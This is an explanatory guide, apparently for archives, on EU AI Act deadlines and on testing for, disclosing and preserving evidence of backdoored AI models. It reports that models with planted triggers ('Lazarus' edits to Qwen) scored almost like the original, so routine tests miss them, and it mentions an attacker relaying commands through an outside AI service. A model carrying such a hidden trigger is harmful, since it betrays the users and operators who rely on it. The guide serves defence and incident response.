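These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that Annex III includes recruitment, credit decisions, law enforcement and the administration of justice, while Annex I covers products such as medical devices and lifts. The new dates are fixed, even if the technical standards meant to help companies comply are late again.

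An assistant that only helps readers find old maps would probably not be high-risk, but one that helps a court research facts or interpret the law might be, even if it searches the same archive. A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, which could matter to a state archive.

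### Testing, reporting and preserving evidence

The supplier should test a model first, but someone independent should test it again, because the person who trained or edited it may also have planted a trigger. Ordinary performance tests are not enough. *Lazare, veni foras* reports a test of command-line work in which the original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 tasks and two copies with Lazarus edits completed 37 each. With one attempt per task, such a small difference would be unlikely to make a buyer suspicious.

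A better test uses the conditions the system will meet in practice. For the records office, these include real catalogue terms, future dates, common error messages and long conversations. A small archive without the staff to do this can ask the supplier for the name of the base model, a list of changes and the results of any audit, then pay a specialist to check them. Someone should repeat the tests after each update.

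An archivist who finds a trigger should first tell the people responsible for the office's security, then the developer and the repository that distributes the file. A national computer emergency response team can help warn other users. If an outside service carried the attacker's commands, its operator also needs to know. After Microsoft shared its findings about SesameOp with OpenAI, OpenAI disabled the account the attacker had apparently used.

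The archivist should not publish the phrase straight away, because anyone who learns it could use it on other copies. The Lazarus researchers shared their discovery with security teams inside and outside Microsoft and spent months developing defences before publishing. During such a delay, however, people who don't know about the problem continue to use the affected files. If an attack is already under way, the office may need to warn them to stop using a model before it can explain the trigger.

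A suspicious file is evidence, so nobody should delete it or try to repair the only copy. The first step is usually to disconnect the machine from the network but leave it switched on, because a decrypted payload may exist only in memory and would be lost if the power were cut. If the program is erasing files, however, saving them may matter more than preserving the memory, and cutting the power may be the right choice.

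An investigator should copy the memory and the whole disk, hash the copies and record who handles them. Analysts can work on further copies in isolation. For an AI system, they also need the exact model files, the retrieval store, any saved memories, the full conversation and the sampling settings, because the same prompt may not produce the same answer twice. The archive should remove a planted document from the retrieval store at once, but keep the original in quarantine with the record of who donated it.
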